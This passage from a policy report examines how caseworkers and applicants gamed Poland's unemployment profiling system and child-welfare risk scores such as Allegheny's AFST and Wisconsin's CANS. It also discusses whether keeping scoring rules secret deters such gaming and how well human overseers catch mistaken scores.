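The ministry refused to publish the questions, the points or the cutoffs, arguing that applicants would use them to manipulate the result. In 2014, a Polish website, *Dziennik Internautów*, published a leaked questionnaire and staff materials. In April 2016, while the system was still in use, an administrative court ruled that the scoring was public information. Niklas notes that the scoring rules came out after that judgment.

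Counselors could always see the questions and the possible answers, and the ministry's handbook told them how to interpret some answers. For example, when a counselor asked what an applicant could do to improve their chances, every listed answer except "I'm not ready to do anything" counted as a good sign. So counselors could tell which way many answers pushed the result, whether or not they knew the exact points.

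The ministry advised counselors to hide the list of possible answers from applicants, who heard an open question and did not know what the counselor had entered. Some did not know they were being profiled. One person interviewed for Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) had never heard which profile they were in, or what the three profiles were. Applicants also had no formal way to appeal.

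### How often counselors changed the profile

In the first six months, counselors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, according to ministry data that Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues cite. About half the counselors had never changed one, and in almost a third of offices, no counselor had. The later figure of under 4 percent suggests that counselors began changing profiles more often, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur don't say which years it covers.

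The ministry took the low override rate as a sign that the tool worked. In internal reports, it proposed relying on counselors' intuition and treating an override as a signal that the tool had measured someone wrongly. But in the same reports, it acknowledged that staff avoided overriding the tool.

Counselors had several reasons to avoid overriding a profile. They had to type a justification for each change, and the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes. The ministry could check these changes. In November 2014, the ministry tried to encourage overrides by adding a list of standard justifications, which saved typing but left the monitoring in place.

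Counselors also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counselor. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counselor had to ask, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. Writing a two-minute justification would have lengthened a four-minute interview by half.

Some counselors were content with the results. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that profile III was a big advantage because "I don't have to take care of them", which left her more time for people she could help. Staff in some offices believed that most people in this profile had registered only for the insurance, which gave them little reason to move anyone to another profile.

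But agreement can't be the whole explanation. In a 2019 survey by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues of one counselor in each of 190 offices, 33 percent said they usually or always left a profile unchanged when it seemed wrong to them. Another 9 percent said they changed it about half the time, and 58 percent said they usually or always did.

Taken at face value, these answers imply that counselors changed roughly six in ten of the profiles they thought were wrong. If they changed 4 percent of all profiles, only about 7 percent looked wrong to them. If they exaggerated and really changed two in ten of the profiles they thought were wrong, the share that looked wrong would be 20 percent. Even then, counselors would have accepted most results without feeling that they were deferring to the tool, possibly because they had already shaped those results through the answers they entered.

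In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 offices, 45 percent said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 88 percent thought the law attached the wrong kinds of help to the profiles. Counselors also complained that a person's profile prevented them from helping. Flaszyńska (2020) objects in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that they had assigned the profile themselves and could have changed it. Flaszyńska thinks that many counselors treated profiling as a bureaucratic duty, and that their training had not made clear enough that the tool was meant to assist their judgment.

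*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts more weight on the policy and on office conditions. The 2025 article *How Context Matters* extends this argument. Earlier research had mostly attributed overreliance on automated systems to limits of human thinking, such as automation bias. The Polish evidence adds the effects of policy, organization, professional norms and the technology itself. A counselor who sees that a profile is wrong but leaves it in place because the ministry may ask about the change is not showing automation bias.

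### Choosing the answer instead of changing the result

Counselors had to record applicants' answers using a fixed list that often didn't include them. When counselors asked what made it hard to find work, applicants mentioned homelessness or a criminal record, but neither was among the 20 or so possible answers, and there was no "other" option. In the 2019 survey, 61 percent of counselors said that they heard answers missing from the list in at least half of their interviews.

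Counselors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about three ways of dealing with homelessness. One was to enter the closest answer. A counselor chose "too much competition" if the main problem was having no address, and poor "self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another was to keep asking until the applicant mentioned a difficulty on the list, such as bad health. The third, used in one office, was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the tool calculated.

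Conditional answers caused similar trouble. Someone might agree to commute three hours a day if the pay were good enough, and the counselor had to decide quickly whether that counted as willingness. Counselors also influenced what people said. 82 percent of them reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews. Some skipped a question when they thought they already knew the answer. For instance, they might infer from a few rejected job offers that a person did not want to work.

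None of this appears in the override rate, as the case of the 52-year-old woman shows. Suppose her counselor thinks she would benefit from training. The counselor can enter the answer worth 7 points, see profile III, change it to profile II and write a justification. Or the counselor can enter the answer worth 0 points, see profile II and accept it. The judgment and the help are the same, but the first is logged as an override and the second as agreement. If every counselor took the easier second route, the override rate would be zero even though counselors were deciding many of the profiles.

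Caseworkers game the tool when they choose an answer for the profile it will produce, but not when they enter the closest answer available. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur write that caseworkers sometimes used the answers to influence results, and the 2022 study by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describes staff working around the tool without openly correcting it. The evidence that this happened is credible but does not show how common it was. The interviews published in 2018 contain clear examples of counselors struggling with awkward answers, but much less about counselors choosing answers to get a particular profile.

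The ministry's data might have helped detect whether answers were being adjusted to keep people out of profile III. If counselors often did this, unusually many total scores would fall just below the cutoff and unusually few just above it. The pattern would not show who had adjusted the answers, because applicants who knew the scoring could also produce it.

### Applicants who aimed for a profile

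The evidence about applicants is anecdotal. Flaszyńska reports that the questionnaire later began to circulate online, and that some people who wanted the office to leave them alone chose answers to get into profile III. She adds that more resourceful applicants chose answers that got them into profile II. She gives no figures for either group. In January 2020 she wrote to all 340 labor offices, and 317 replied. One office she quotes wrote that some people had used profile III to avoid job offers. Staff could have inferred this from applicants' behavior without knowing what the applicants had read or intended.

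In the first half of 2019, 41 percent of new registrants gave health insurance as their main reason for registering. That answer added 4 points, so anyone who knew the scoring and wanted training would have avoided it. This suggests that many applicants were not trying to reach profile II, or did not know how. The figure does not show how many answered honestly and how many chose the answer to get profile III.

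### Audit, judgment and abolition

In *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich* (2016), an application to the Constitutional Tribunal, Poland's human rights ombudsman Adam Bodnar objected that unemployed people had no adequate way to challenge their profile. On June 6, 2018, the Tribunal unanimously ruled part of the scheme unconstitutional, but on the narrower ground that the government had listed the personal data used for profiling in a ministerial regulation when the constitution required a statute. The judges discontinued the rest of the case.

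Parliament could have met that objection by moving the list into a statute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur argue that this would not have resolved a deeper conflict with the law. Under the statute, a profile was supposed to match a person's needs, but the ministry had set the cutoffs to get the share of people it wanted in each profile. Most of the work on the tool was finished before parliament passed the statute, and some of its developers saw the tool as a way around legal duties they considered misguided.

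In 2019, the Supreme Audit Office found that in most of the offices it inspected, applicants had trouble understanding some of the questions and there were doubts about how to interpret the suggested answers, which could have led to the wrong profile. The auditors also called the exclusion of people in profile III discriminatory and concluded that the lack of support had helped keep them unemployed.

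Parliament abolished the profiles in an act of April 26, 2019, and offices stopped assigning them that June. The questionnaire remained available as an optional interview aid. The ministry kept the method of calculating the two scales but no longer required a score, and it let counselors type in answers that were not on the list. All 317 offices that replied to Flaszyńska said they could still identify people who were far from finding work. One office had introduced its own letter categories, using A for the old profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III.

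## Whether secrecy prevents gaming, and what workers could be told

Wisconsin caseworkers knew that worse CANS ratings brought in more money, and they routinely gamed the tool. Allegheny County told its screeners little about the AFST, and the only sign of gaming there is one ambiguous remark. Secrecy could explain this difference, but it may have little to do with it, because Allegheny's screeners also had few inputs they could change and less to gain by changing them.

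### Five tools compared

The table compares the tools on four conditions that could affect gaming. It includes 7ei, the team assessment that the Wisconsin agency used alongside CANS.

| Tool | Inputs workers can alter | What they gain | What they know of the rules | Open override | Gaming found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFST | Allegation categories, people listed | Avoiding or triggering a default decision | Little, by policy | Yes, but managers track it | One ambiguous remark |
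| DCDA | Few, and none during a meeting | Little, since no decision follows automatically | Little, despite training | Not needed | None reported |
| CANS | All ratings | Higher payments, fewer moves, less conflict | Worse ratings pay more | Only a separate request for extra money | 18 of 20 interviewees recognized it |
| Polish profiling | 16 of 24 answers | Access to help, or fewer people to serve | Questions and listed answers, but officially not the points | Yes, with a logged reason | Some, extent unknown |
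| 7ei | All scores, as a team | No money | How to score each area | Not needed | None reported |

Gaming appears where workers supply most of the answers and the result decides something they care about. The 7ei row is the most useful because it shows that knowing the rules was not enough to produce gaming. The same agency's staff knew that assessment well and could enter any score they agreed on, but apparently had no reason to enter a false one. Keeping the points secret did not prevent gaming in Poland, because the listed answers revealed so much about the scoring.

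The override column is harder to interpret. Polish counselors could change any profile but still gamed the tool, which suggests that workers don't do so only because they lack an open way to disagree. But in both Poland and Wisconsin, overriding the tool took longer than changing an answer, and in Poland the ministry could check overrides. An override probably reduces gaming only if it is about as easy and as safe for the worker as altering the inputs.

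This is not a controlled comparison, because the tools served different purposes in different places and the conditions tend to occur together. The AFST combined secrecy with inputs that were hard to alter, so we can't tell from its record which mattered. Researchers also searched much harder for gaming in Wisconsin than in Colorado. A county could test the effect of secrecy directly by giving a random half of its new screeners the full list of variables, then comparing how often each half changed the people or allegations on a referral between runs of the tool.

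### The case for keeping workers uninformed

To lower a score, a worker has to know which input to change, and to get it below a cutoff, the worker also has to know how much to change that input. Hiding the rules makes both harder to work out. Secrecy also takes an agency almost no resources to adopt, whereas checking every record for false entries would take staff it doesn't have.

Altered records can cause harm long after the decision. In Wisconsin, the ratings that set a foster parent's pay also guided the child's therapy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite CANS as a data source with "serious data provenance concerns", quoting Saxena and Guha. Altered records could also distort new tools. If screeners regularly left fathers off referrals to keep scores down, developers would train the next model on records that omitted those fathers.

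Cofone and Strandburg are law professors who distrust most claims that secrecy prevents gaming. Even they accept that a secret rule is sometimes the best one available, because an accurate rule that nobody could game would be too difficult or expensive to build. They think such cases are rare. In their analysis, disclosing a fact about a tool seriously increases gaming only if four conditions hold:

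- The tool measures what it is meant to measure loosely enough to leave room for manipulation.
- The disclosed fact concerns something people can change.
- Changing it costs them less than they gain.
- The change improves their result without making them more deserving of it, or showing more accurately that they already were.

The article is about people whom a tool judges, such as loan applicants, and the second condition works differently for caseworkers. Telling a father that his jail record counts gives him nothing to game, because he cannot erase it, but a screener who knows that it counts can leave him off the referral. Telling caseworkers what counts therefore carries a risk that telling families doesn't, at least for any fact that enters the score through a person the worker lists.

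The fourth condition favors telling workers more. A screener who removes a father from a referral because he is in prison and never sees the child may be correcting the score. Cofone and Strandburg call this strategic error correction, and they argue that anyone who wants secrecy for a moderately accurate tool should explain why gaming is more likely than correction. The AFST leaves a lot of room for correction, since fewer than half of the referrals it flagged as high-risk in testing led to a child's removal from home.

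They also warn that an organization may cite gaming when it wants to hide poor decisions. This does not describe Allegheny well, because the county published the variables and invited researchers in. The county's policy had a different weakness, in that it kept information from the people best placed to notice mistakes. A fault that turned family records into zeros lasted two and a half years without their knowing.

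### How people learn hidden rules

Secrecy can prevent gaming only while the rules stay hidden. Allegheny's screeners learned to guess scores from experience and from one another, and a Polish website published the questionnaire and staff materials in the year profiling began. In Germany, volunteers pooled their own data to try to reconstruct the secret formula behind SCHUFA, the country's main credit score, an example given in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021). Cofone and Strandburg cite research in which Uber drivers used online communities to game the company's software, and Uber kept changing the software in response.

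What people learn this way is incomplete, and Allegheny's screeners were wrong about some of the influences on the score. Someone trying to game a tool may therefore act on a false belief, which protects the tool in some cases and causes new errors in others.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues model this problem mathematically. An organization uses a rule f to accept or reject people. Anyone who expects to be rejected can change their details, and will do so if they think it will get them accepted and is worth the effort or expense. When the organization hides f, people estimate it from other people's results. They then change their details to satisfy their estimate, f̂, but the organization still judges them by f.

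The price of opacity is the resulting loss of accuracy:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Secrecy makes the decisions less accurate if the organization misjudges a larger share of people when they respond to their estimate of the rule than when they know the real rule.

Small mistakes in the estimate can have large effects. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 60, and knows that applicants can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more creditworthy. It therefore requires a score of 70. If applicants know the cutoff, those with true scores between 60 and 69 raise them to 70 and get the loan, while those below 60 can't reach it, so the bank lends to exactly the people it wants to.

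Now the bank hides its bar of 70, and applicants think it is 68. Those between 60 and 67 raise their scores to 68 and fail. Those at 68 and 69 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail too. Because of a two-point error, every qualified applicant who started between 60 and 69 is refused the loan. If applicants had thought the bar was 73, only those between 60 and 62 would have given up on a loan they could have had.

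In this model, secrecy changes results only by failing people who would pass under the open rule. Some of the people whose results change are unqualified, and rejecting them makes the decisions more accurate, but they can't outnumber the open rule's errors. If the open rule misjudges 5 percent of applicants and secrecy changes the result for 14 percent, at most 5 of those 14 points are corrections and at least 9 are new errors, so accuracy falls by at least 4 points. In general, the price of opacity is positive whenever secrecy changes the result for more than twice the share of people the open rule misjudges.

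The researchers tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform, by simulating applicants who each learned the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, keeping the rule secret raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. One simulated borrower would have got a loan on her real details, but most of her contacts had been refused, so she wrongly concluded that she needed to change her details and was refused because of the change.

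Secrecy can also make a rule more accurate. Ghalme and colleagues constructed a population in which people responded mistakenly to a hidden rule, however many examples they saw, and their mistakes made it more accurate than the open rule.

### When a worker changes the wrong input

A caseworker can make the same kind of mistake as the borrower. An invented tool scores referrals as follows and recommends an investigation at 12 or more:

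score = 4 × recent referrals + 3 × adults − 2 × other children

A screener thinks two families are safe and wants to keep both scores below 12. The screener has to submit the record before seeing the score, and believes that every extra person raises the score.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Recent referrals | 2 | 2 |
| Adults | 2 | 3 |
| Other children | 2 | 2 |
| Score from the full record | 10 | 13 |
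| Rule hidden: screener leaves off both other children | 14 | 17 |
| Rule known: screener makes only changes that help | 10 (no change) | 10 (leaves off one adult) |

Suppose the full record gives the right answer for both families, so only Family B needs an investigation. When the rule is hidden, the screener's change pushes Family A over the threshold and causes a needless visit, while Family B gets the investigation it needs despite the screener's attempt to prevent it. When the rule is known, the screener leaves Family A's record alone but hides the danger in Family B.

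If 100 referrals include ten like Family A and five like Family B, and the tool is right about the rest, secrecy causes ten errors and openness causes five. The difference, called the price of opacity, is 5 percentage points. Secrecy also produces 15 false records, compared with five under the open rule. If five referrals were like Family A and ten like Family B, the price of opacity would be −5 points, and secrecy would be more accurate.

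The formula counts a needless visit and a missed child as one error each. An agency that considers a missed child much worse could reasonably prefer secrecy even if it leads to more errors overall. The agency would have less reason to prefer secrecy if screeners could re-run the tool, because this screener would see Family A's score rise, re-enter the children and learn which way the rule works.

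### What the model leaves out

Ghalme and colleagues' model concerns people who are being judged and want a favorable result for themselves. Caseworkers act for other people, and may want a high score for one family and a low one for the next. Many don't want any particular score. Unlike loan applicants, caseworkers can override the score, and they see far more results. Seeing more results should help them estimate how the tool scores cases, which reduces both the errors that secrecy causes and the protection it gives against gaming.

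The model also assumes that the organization designed its rule to withstand gaming by people who know it, as the bank did by setting its bar at 70. The AFST's developers did not do this, as far as their published reports show. Disclosing how a tool works when it wasn't designed to withstand gaming could do more harm than the model predicts. The result therefore supports designing tools that still work after disclosure more strongly than it supports publishing the weights of existing ones.

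### Later work on hidden and partly hidden rules

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) extend this argument to an organization that keeps changing its rule while people respond to a weighted average of the old ones. They prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the organization's mistakes in the worst case. In some settings the factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people forget old rules more slowly. If γ is 0.8, there could be about five times as many mistakes. The setting resembles Allegheny's, where some workers' beliefs fitted the AFST's first version better than its second, but a worst-case result doesn't show how many mistakes a real office would make.

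*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) considers partial disclosure, in which an organization announces several possible rules and privately uses one of them. For example, an employer might tell applicants that the interview will test one of two skills without saying which. Cautious people then change their details only if the change would satisfy every rule on the list. On data constructed to illustrate the effect, accuracy was 88.4 percent when people knew the exact rule, 94.5 percent when they knew it was one of two, and 99.2 percent when they knew it was one of three. Across the paper's experiments, accuracy was typically highest at an intermediate level of ambiguity, not at full secrecy or full disclosure.

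Fairness may follow a similar pattern. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) finds that gaps between groups can be smallest when people know part of the rule.

These results rest on theory and simulated behavior, and none involves caseworkers. A worker willing to gamble on one of three possible rules would not behave as Hikri and Rosenfeld assume. Still, their work suggests that an agency need not choose between telling workers everything and telling them nothing. A county could tell workers that the type of allegation affects the score without saying how much each type adds.

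### What Allegheny's workers wanted to see

For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), the researchers who had observed Allegheny's hotline asked 12 of its screeners and supervisors about ten possible changes to the AFST. They showed sketches of seven and described the other three. They held the interviews during working hours, so they did not discuss any design with all 12 workers.

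| Design | Workers' response |
|---|---|
| Let the worker add or remove information and see a new score | All 8 expected it to help |
| Show which factors the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 found it helpful |
| Point out factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Show outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 expected it to be at least somewhat useful |
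| Show workers how their own past decisions turned out | 4 of 6 expected it to be at least somewhat helpful |
| Warn that a case is unusual and explain why | Better received than the probability curve |
| Show the score's uncertainty as a probability curve | Most found it unhelpful |

The other three designs were prompts for discussion: asking the tool questions, comparing the worker's idea of risk with the one built into the tool, and measuring the quality of decisions.

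Workers wanted to know how much each factor counted and the details behind it, not just which factors were used. One screener, shown a sketch that listed a mother's fourth referral, wanted to know what the reports said, because all four might concern the same incident. A supervisor wanted to see even the factors they considered irrelevant, because these would help them justify an override.

The probability curve failed partly because it didn't match what workers meant by uncertainty. One worker expected it to be confusing, and others said they would just read the peak. Workers were more familiar with the problem of missing information. A screener recalled a child with serious behavioral health diagnoses who got a low score, apparently because another county had provided the treatment. A warning about missing records would have been useful to the screener, but a curve around the low score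 might not have been.

One supervisor responded to the sketch of similar cases with the objection in the paper's title, "It's not this case." Another worker worried that past outcomes would reinforce old biases. Others thought the comparison would make decisions more consistent or give them evidence to support a recommendation. One screener wanted to turn feedback on past decisions into a contest, but two workers feared that managers would use it against them.

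The most popular design would let workers remove information and see how the score changed, but it also looks the most open to gaming. Workers wanted to remove dead relatives, for example, or a jail term from ten years ago. Some of them anticipated the risk of gaming. Two screeners suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, and a supervisor suggested requiring a written reason for each change.

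With those safeguards, the design could reduce the harm that gaming does to records. The father would stay on the official referral, and the supervisor would see a score of 17 with him, a score of 9 without him, and a note that he is in prison. Wisconsin could similarly let caseworkers enter honest CANS ratings and request a higher payment beside them, provided the request took no longer than changing the ratings.

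The study measured what workers expected to find useful, not whether they made better decisions. Nobody used a working version of any design. Screeners might like a tool that lets them remove whatever they disagree with, but it could also lead them to discard good warnings.

### Options between secrecy and full disclosure

Agencies could start by telling workers the tool's limits, including what it predicts, over what period, and how often it is wrong. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing error rates by group creates no real risk of gaming, because the rates don't show anyone which input to change. But workers may use the limits selectively, as Douglas County's teams did when they criticized only the scores they disagreed with.

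A list of the data the model excludes would also be safe to share in most cases. If Douglas County had put "parents' adult criminal records not included" on the screen, a team would have had less reason to think that a low score already accounted for a father's convictions. The list has to be updated whenever the model changes, or it will go out of date as Allegheny's launch training did. An outdated list could mislead workers more than no list, because its official status would give them a reason to trust it.

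Showing the main factors behind each score would answer the workers' most common question and fit how they already work. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of screening in a Colorado county, reports that teams spend much of their five to ten minutes on a case weighing factors that raise or lower the risk. But the display would also show workers which entry to change to get a different score, and it could mislead them when variables overlap, as the AFST's counts of recent referrals do.

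Explanations can also make people trust a tool too much. Kawakami and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations led people to follow a tool's output even when it contained large errors that they might otherwise have noticed. A screener who sees "father's jail record" beside a score of 19 may find the reason convincing and not ask whether the father lives with the child. However, *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which transparent algorithms helped experts follow accurate recommendations and reject inaccurate ones.

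Screeners who have already read the file are better able to question an explanation, so an agency could show the factors only after the screener has recorded a recommendation. Douglas County's experience suggests, though, that some workers would then just look for reasons to reject the score. The agency should test the display with a few screeners first and include some cases whose scores are known to be wrong.

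A practice version of the tool, built from closed cases, would let workers experiment without affecting a live referral. They could remove one person at a time from a case, which they can rarely do now, and see that an extra child may raise one family's score and lower another's. The agency could also show what later happened to the child, so that workers learned when to trust a score as well as how to predict it. However, workers could learn to game the tool more efficiently this way than under any other option. A practice version makes most sense for tools like the AFST, whose inputs come mainly from records, and least for CANS, whose users could rehearse the easiest way to reach a given payment. The practice cases would have to include ordinary families, because memorable ones alone would teach workers the wrong patterns.

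If an agency wants to withhold something, the best candidates are the exact weights and cutoffs for entries that workers choose themselves. In the AFST, those entries are mainly the allegation categories. A screener who knows the weight on a parent's months in jail can do little with it except leave the parent out, and the county can check for that directly. The AFST's weights are barely secret anyway, since Allegheny offers them to anyone who asks.

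Logging input changes would detect some gaming without hiding anything from workers. Allegheny could use the AFST's run history to find referrals where someone was removed between runs, and then ask the screener why. If Poland had logged changed answers as well as overrides, workers would have had one less reason to change answers instead of overriding the tool. But screeners who expect to be questioned about every change may avoid making legitimate corrections, such as removing an uncle who moved out last year.

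## What the cases imply for human oversight

Agencies that use risk scores usually promise that a person will make the final decision. This protects families only if that person can recognize a bad score and act on what they know. The cases suggest that an overseer needs five things.

| What the overseer needs | What happened in the cases |
|---|---|
| Information that doesn't come from the score | Allegheny's screeners could read the county's records themselves, and they investigated many families whose scores were too low because of a software fault. |
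| Some grasp of the score's limits | Douglas County teams assumed that a parent's convictions raised the score, but the model had no data on them. |
| Time | Polish counselors had about five minutes for a whole interview, and an override required a written justification. |
| Authority to disagree | Allegheny's supervisors could override a high-risk flag, but some felt that monthly reviews limited how often. |
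| Feedback on outcomes | Allegheny's screeners learned at once whether they had guessed a score correctly, but rarely what happened to the child. |

None of these offices clearly had all five. The teams in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial probably came closest, because their training included examples of misleading scores and their managers let them disregard the score.

One of the five is often of little use without another. A supervisor with authority but no independent information has no good basis for choosing which scores to override. A screener who knows the father is in prison but worries about the monthly review may follow the score anyway.

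### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks governments expect too much of the people who oversee algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, some of them written for the AFST. Some policies restrict only decisions that software makes alone. Others allow a tool as long as staff keep discretion over the final decision. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the person can override the tool, understands it and considers other information.

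Green first argues that most people can't do what these policies ask. In studies, people struggle to judge which predictions are accurate and tend to override ones they should have followed. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also sees a contradiction in the job itself. An agency adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check the tool's predictions, which is harder than making their own.

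If that is right, a rule requiring human oversight can do harm, because it makes a poor tool look safe. Legislators who would otherwise reject a biased tool may accept it because a person makes the final decision. The rule also shifts blame onto the people who use the tool. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief and the companies had chosen to put an unreliable system into use.

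Green finds the same false comfort in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and it must then be good enough to justify that influence.

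Counselors could change any profile in Poland's profiling system, but even careful checking could not have made the system's points a good measure of who needed help.

In place of these policies, Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show through experiments that staff can oversee it, and win public approval. The more discretion a decision requires, the smaller the tool's role should be. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, Green would allow only a trustworthy tool, and only if research showed that it improved people's decisions. Hotline screening clearly needs discretion, so under this proposal Allegheny would have needed evidence like that from the Colorado trial before August 2016.

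### The reply from Allegheny County

Green acknowledges one study with contrary findings, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, on the software fault in Allegheny's tool. Staff did not simply follow wrong scores, and many of their departures from the tool were useful. The researchers think this was possible because screeners could still read the original records, had time to do so, had learned the job without a score and were free to contradict the tool, but they could not vary these conditions to test them. Having learned the job without a score may matter less than they thought, since Cheng and Chouldechova later found that newer screeners handled low scores about as well as senior ones.

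There is reason to expect a hotline to differ from the settings Green relies on. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as a pilot identifying a fault or a doctor reading a scan, where a right answer already exists. Call screeners deal with a forecast, and in forecasting tasks researchers have more often found that people distrust the software. The same paper cites a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. Much as in Allegheny, their oversight worked for only one kind of error. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but for violent offenses they were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly lenient.

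The Allegheny evidence also has a limit that supports Green's argument. Screeners made many good decisions despite the fault, but they never discovered it. Overriding a score can protect one family while leaving the fault in place for later cases.

Green's proposed review before adoption might well have missed the fault too, because the model itself worked as designed. Someone had to compare the scores on the screen with scores recalculated from the correct records to find it. An agency therefore needs routine technical checks as well as people who can disagree with individual scores.

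Green is more persuasive about oversight policies than about the people who carry them out. The Allegheny case shows that staff can make useful overrides, but it gives no reason to think that a law requiring "human oversight" would produce the same result in an office where workers can't see the records or have no time to read them.

### Experiments on overseers

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on this question. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

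They first recruited 528 other people to act as applicants. These applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work with no AI (460 people), the fair AI (474) or the generic AI (477). The screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic. The researchers also told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

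The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when either AI graded the first applicant two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. But the advice still changed which gender they favored. Without AI, they somewhat favored women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they favored men. Over thousands of decisions, people who often reject a biased AI's recommendations can still shift toward the group it favors.

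Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred men or Germans were also more likely to choose them, and this effect was about as strong with either AI as without one. The paper describes the low agreement as algorithm aversion, which is fair, since following the advice would have earned most participants more money. But the result for the generic AI shows that aversion doesn't protect people from a tool's bias.

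The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The conclusion is sound for overseers in the same position as these professionals, who saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI did and so had no independent information with which to catch a mistake. They also had a financial reason to accept biased advice. A call screener who has just spoken to a child's teacher is better placed to catch the tool's mistakes.

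In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions were right. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which suggests an overseer's independence depends partly on what the organization rewards.

Explanations have had mixed results. Walter's (2023) policy brief describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which more participants identified an algorithm's bias when they were given a simple explanation of it than when they had no extra information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Both findings can hold, because someone can recognize that a tool is biased in general without being able to spot which of its recommendations are wrong. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's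 study had been told about the bias, and their decisions still shifted in its direction.

Another approach is to require people to make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's suggestion. Green considers this promising, and laboratory studies support it. But in recordings from Douglas County, where teams worked this way, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues found that when the score differed from a team's judgment, workers usually looked for faults in the tool.

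### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Agencies often judge oversight by how frequently staff override the tool, but they disagree about what a low rate means. Poland's labor ministry took it as a sign that its tool worked. Under some of the European and British guidance in Green's survey, it would be a sign of rubber-stamping, and a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the software too often.

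An invented example shows why either reading could be wrong. Two offices each receive 200 referrals that a tool flags as high-risk. In each office, 140 flags are right, meaning that a child is in danger, and 60 are wrong.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags that staff override | 45 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Right flags that staff override | 5 of 140 | 40 of 140 |
| Override rate | 25% | 25% |
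| Safe families investigated | 15 | 50 |
| Families in danger left without a visit | 5 | 40 |

Both offices override 50 flags, but Office A mostly corrects the tool's mistakes, while Office B mostly introduces new ones. If Office B had chosen its 50 overrides at random, it would have overridden about 15 wrong flags and 35 right ones, so its staff are doing worse than chance. A manager who sees only the 25 percent override rate would treat the two offices alike.

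Setting a target could make matters worse. Suppose the manager tells both offices to reduce their override rate to 10 percent, or 20 overrides. Office A would have to investigate 30 more families, and at least 25 of them would be safe. Staff could just as easily meet a minimum rate without improving their decisions, by overriding whichever flags took the least work to explain.

### Counting right and wrong overrides separately

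A better measure would use two rates:

useful override rate = wrong flags overridden ÷ all wrong flags

harmful override rate = right flags overridden ÷ all right flags

Office A's rate is 75 percent on the first measure and about 4 percent on the second. Office B's rates are 17 and 29 percent. An agency should also measure how often staff investigate a family whose score is misleadingly low and how often they investigate one whose low score is right.

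The agency first has to decide what makes a flag wrong. If the software misread a record, recalculating the score will reveal the error, even for a referral that staff closed. Such recalculation made the Allegheny studies possible. But a correctly calculated score gives only a probability. If half of the children who score 20 are later removed from home, the other half's scores were not necessarily mistakes that a careful screener should have caught. An agency therefore can't achieve a useful override rate of 100 percent, and it makes more sense to compare the rate between offices or from one year to the next.

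The larger difficulty is that overriding a high-risk flag usually closes the referral, so nobody visits the family or finds out whether the child was in danger. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Office B's files would show 150 flagged families investigated and danger found in 100 of them. The files would look the same if the office had received 100 right flags and 100 wrong ones, and had overridden 50 of the wrong ones. Staff would then have left none of the flagged families in danger without a visit, whereas Office B's staff left 40.

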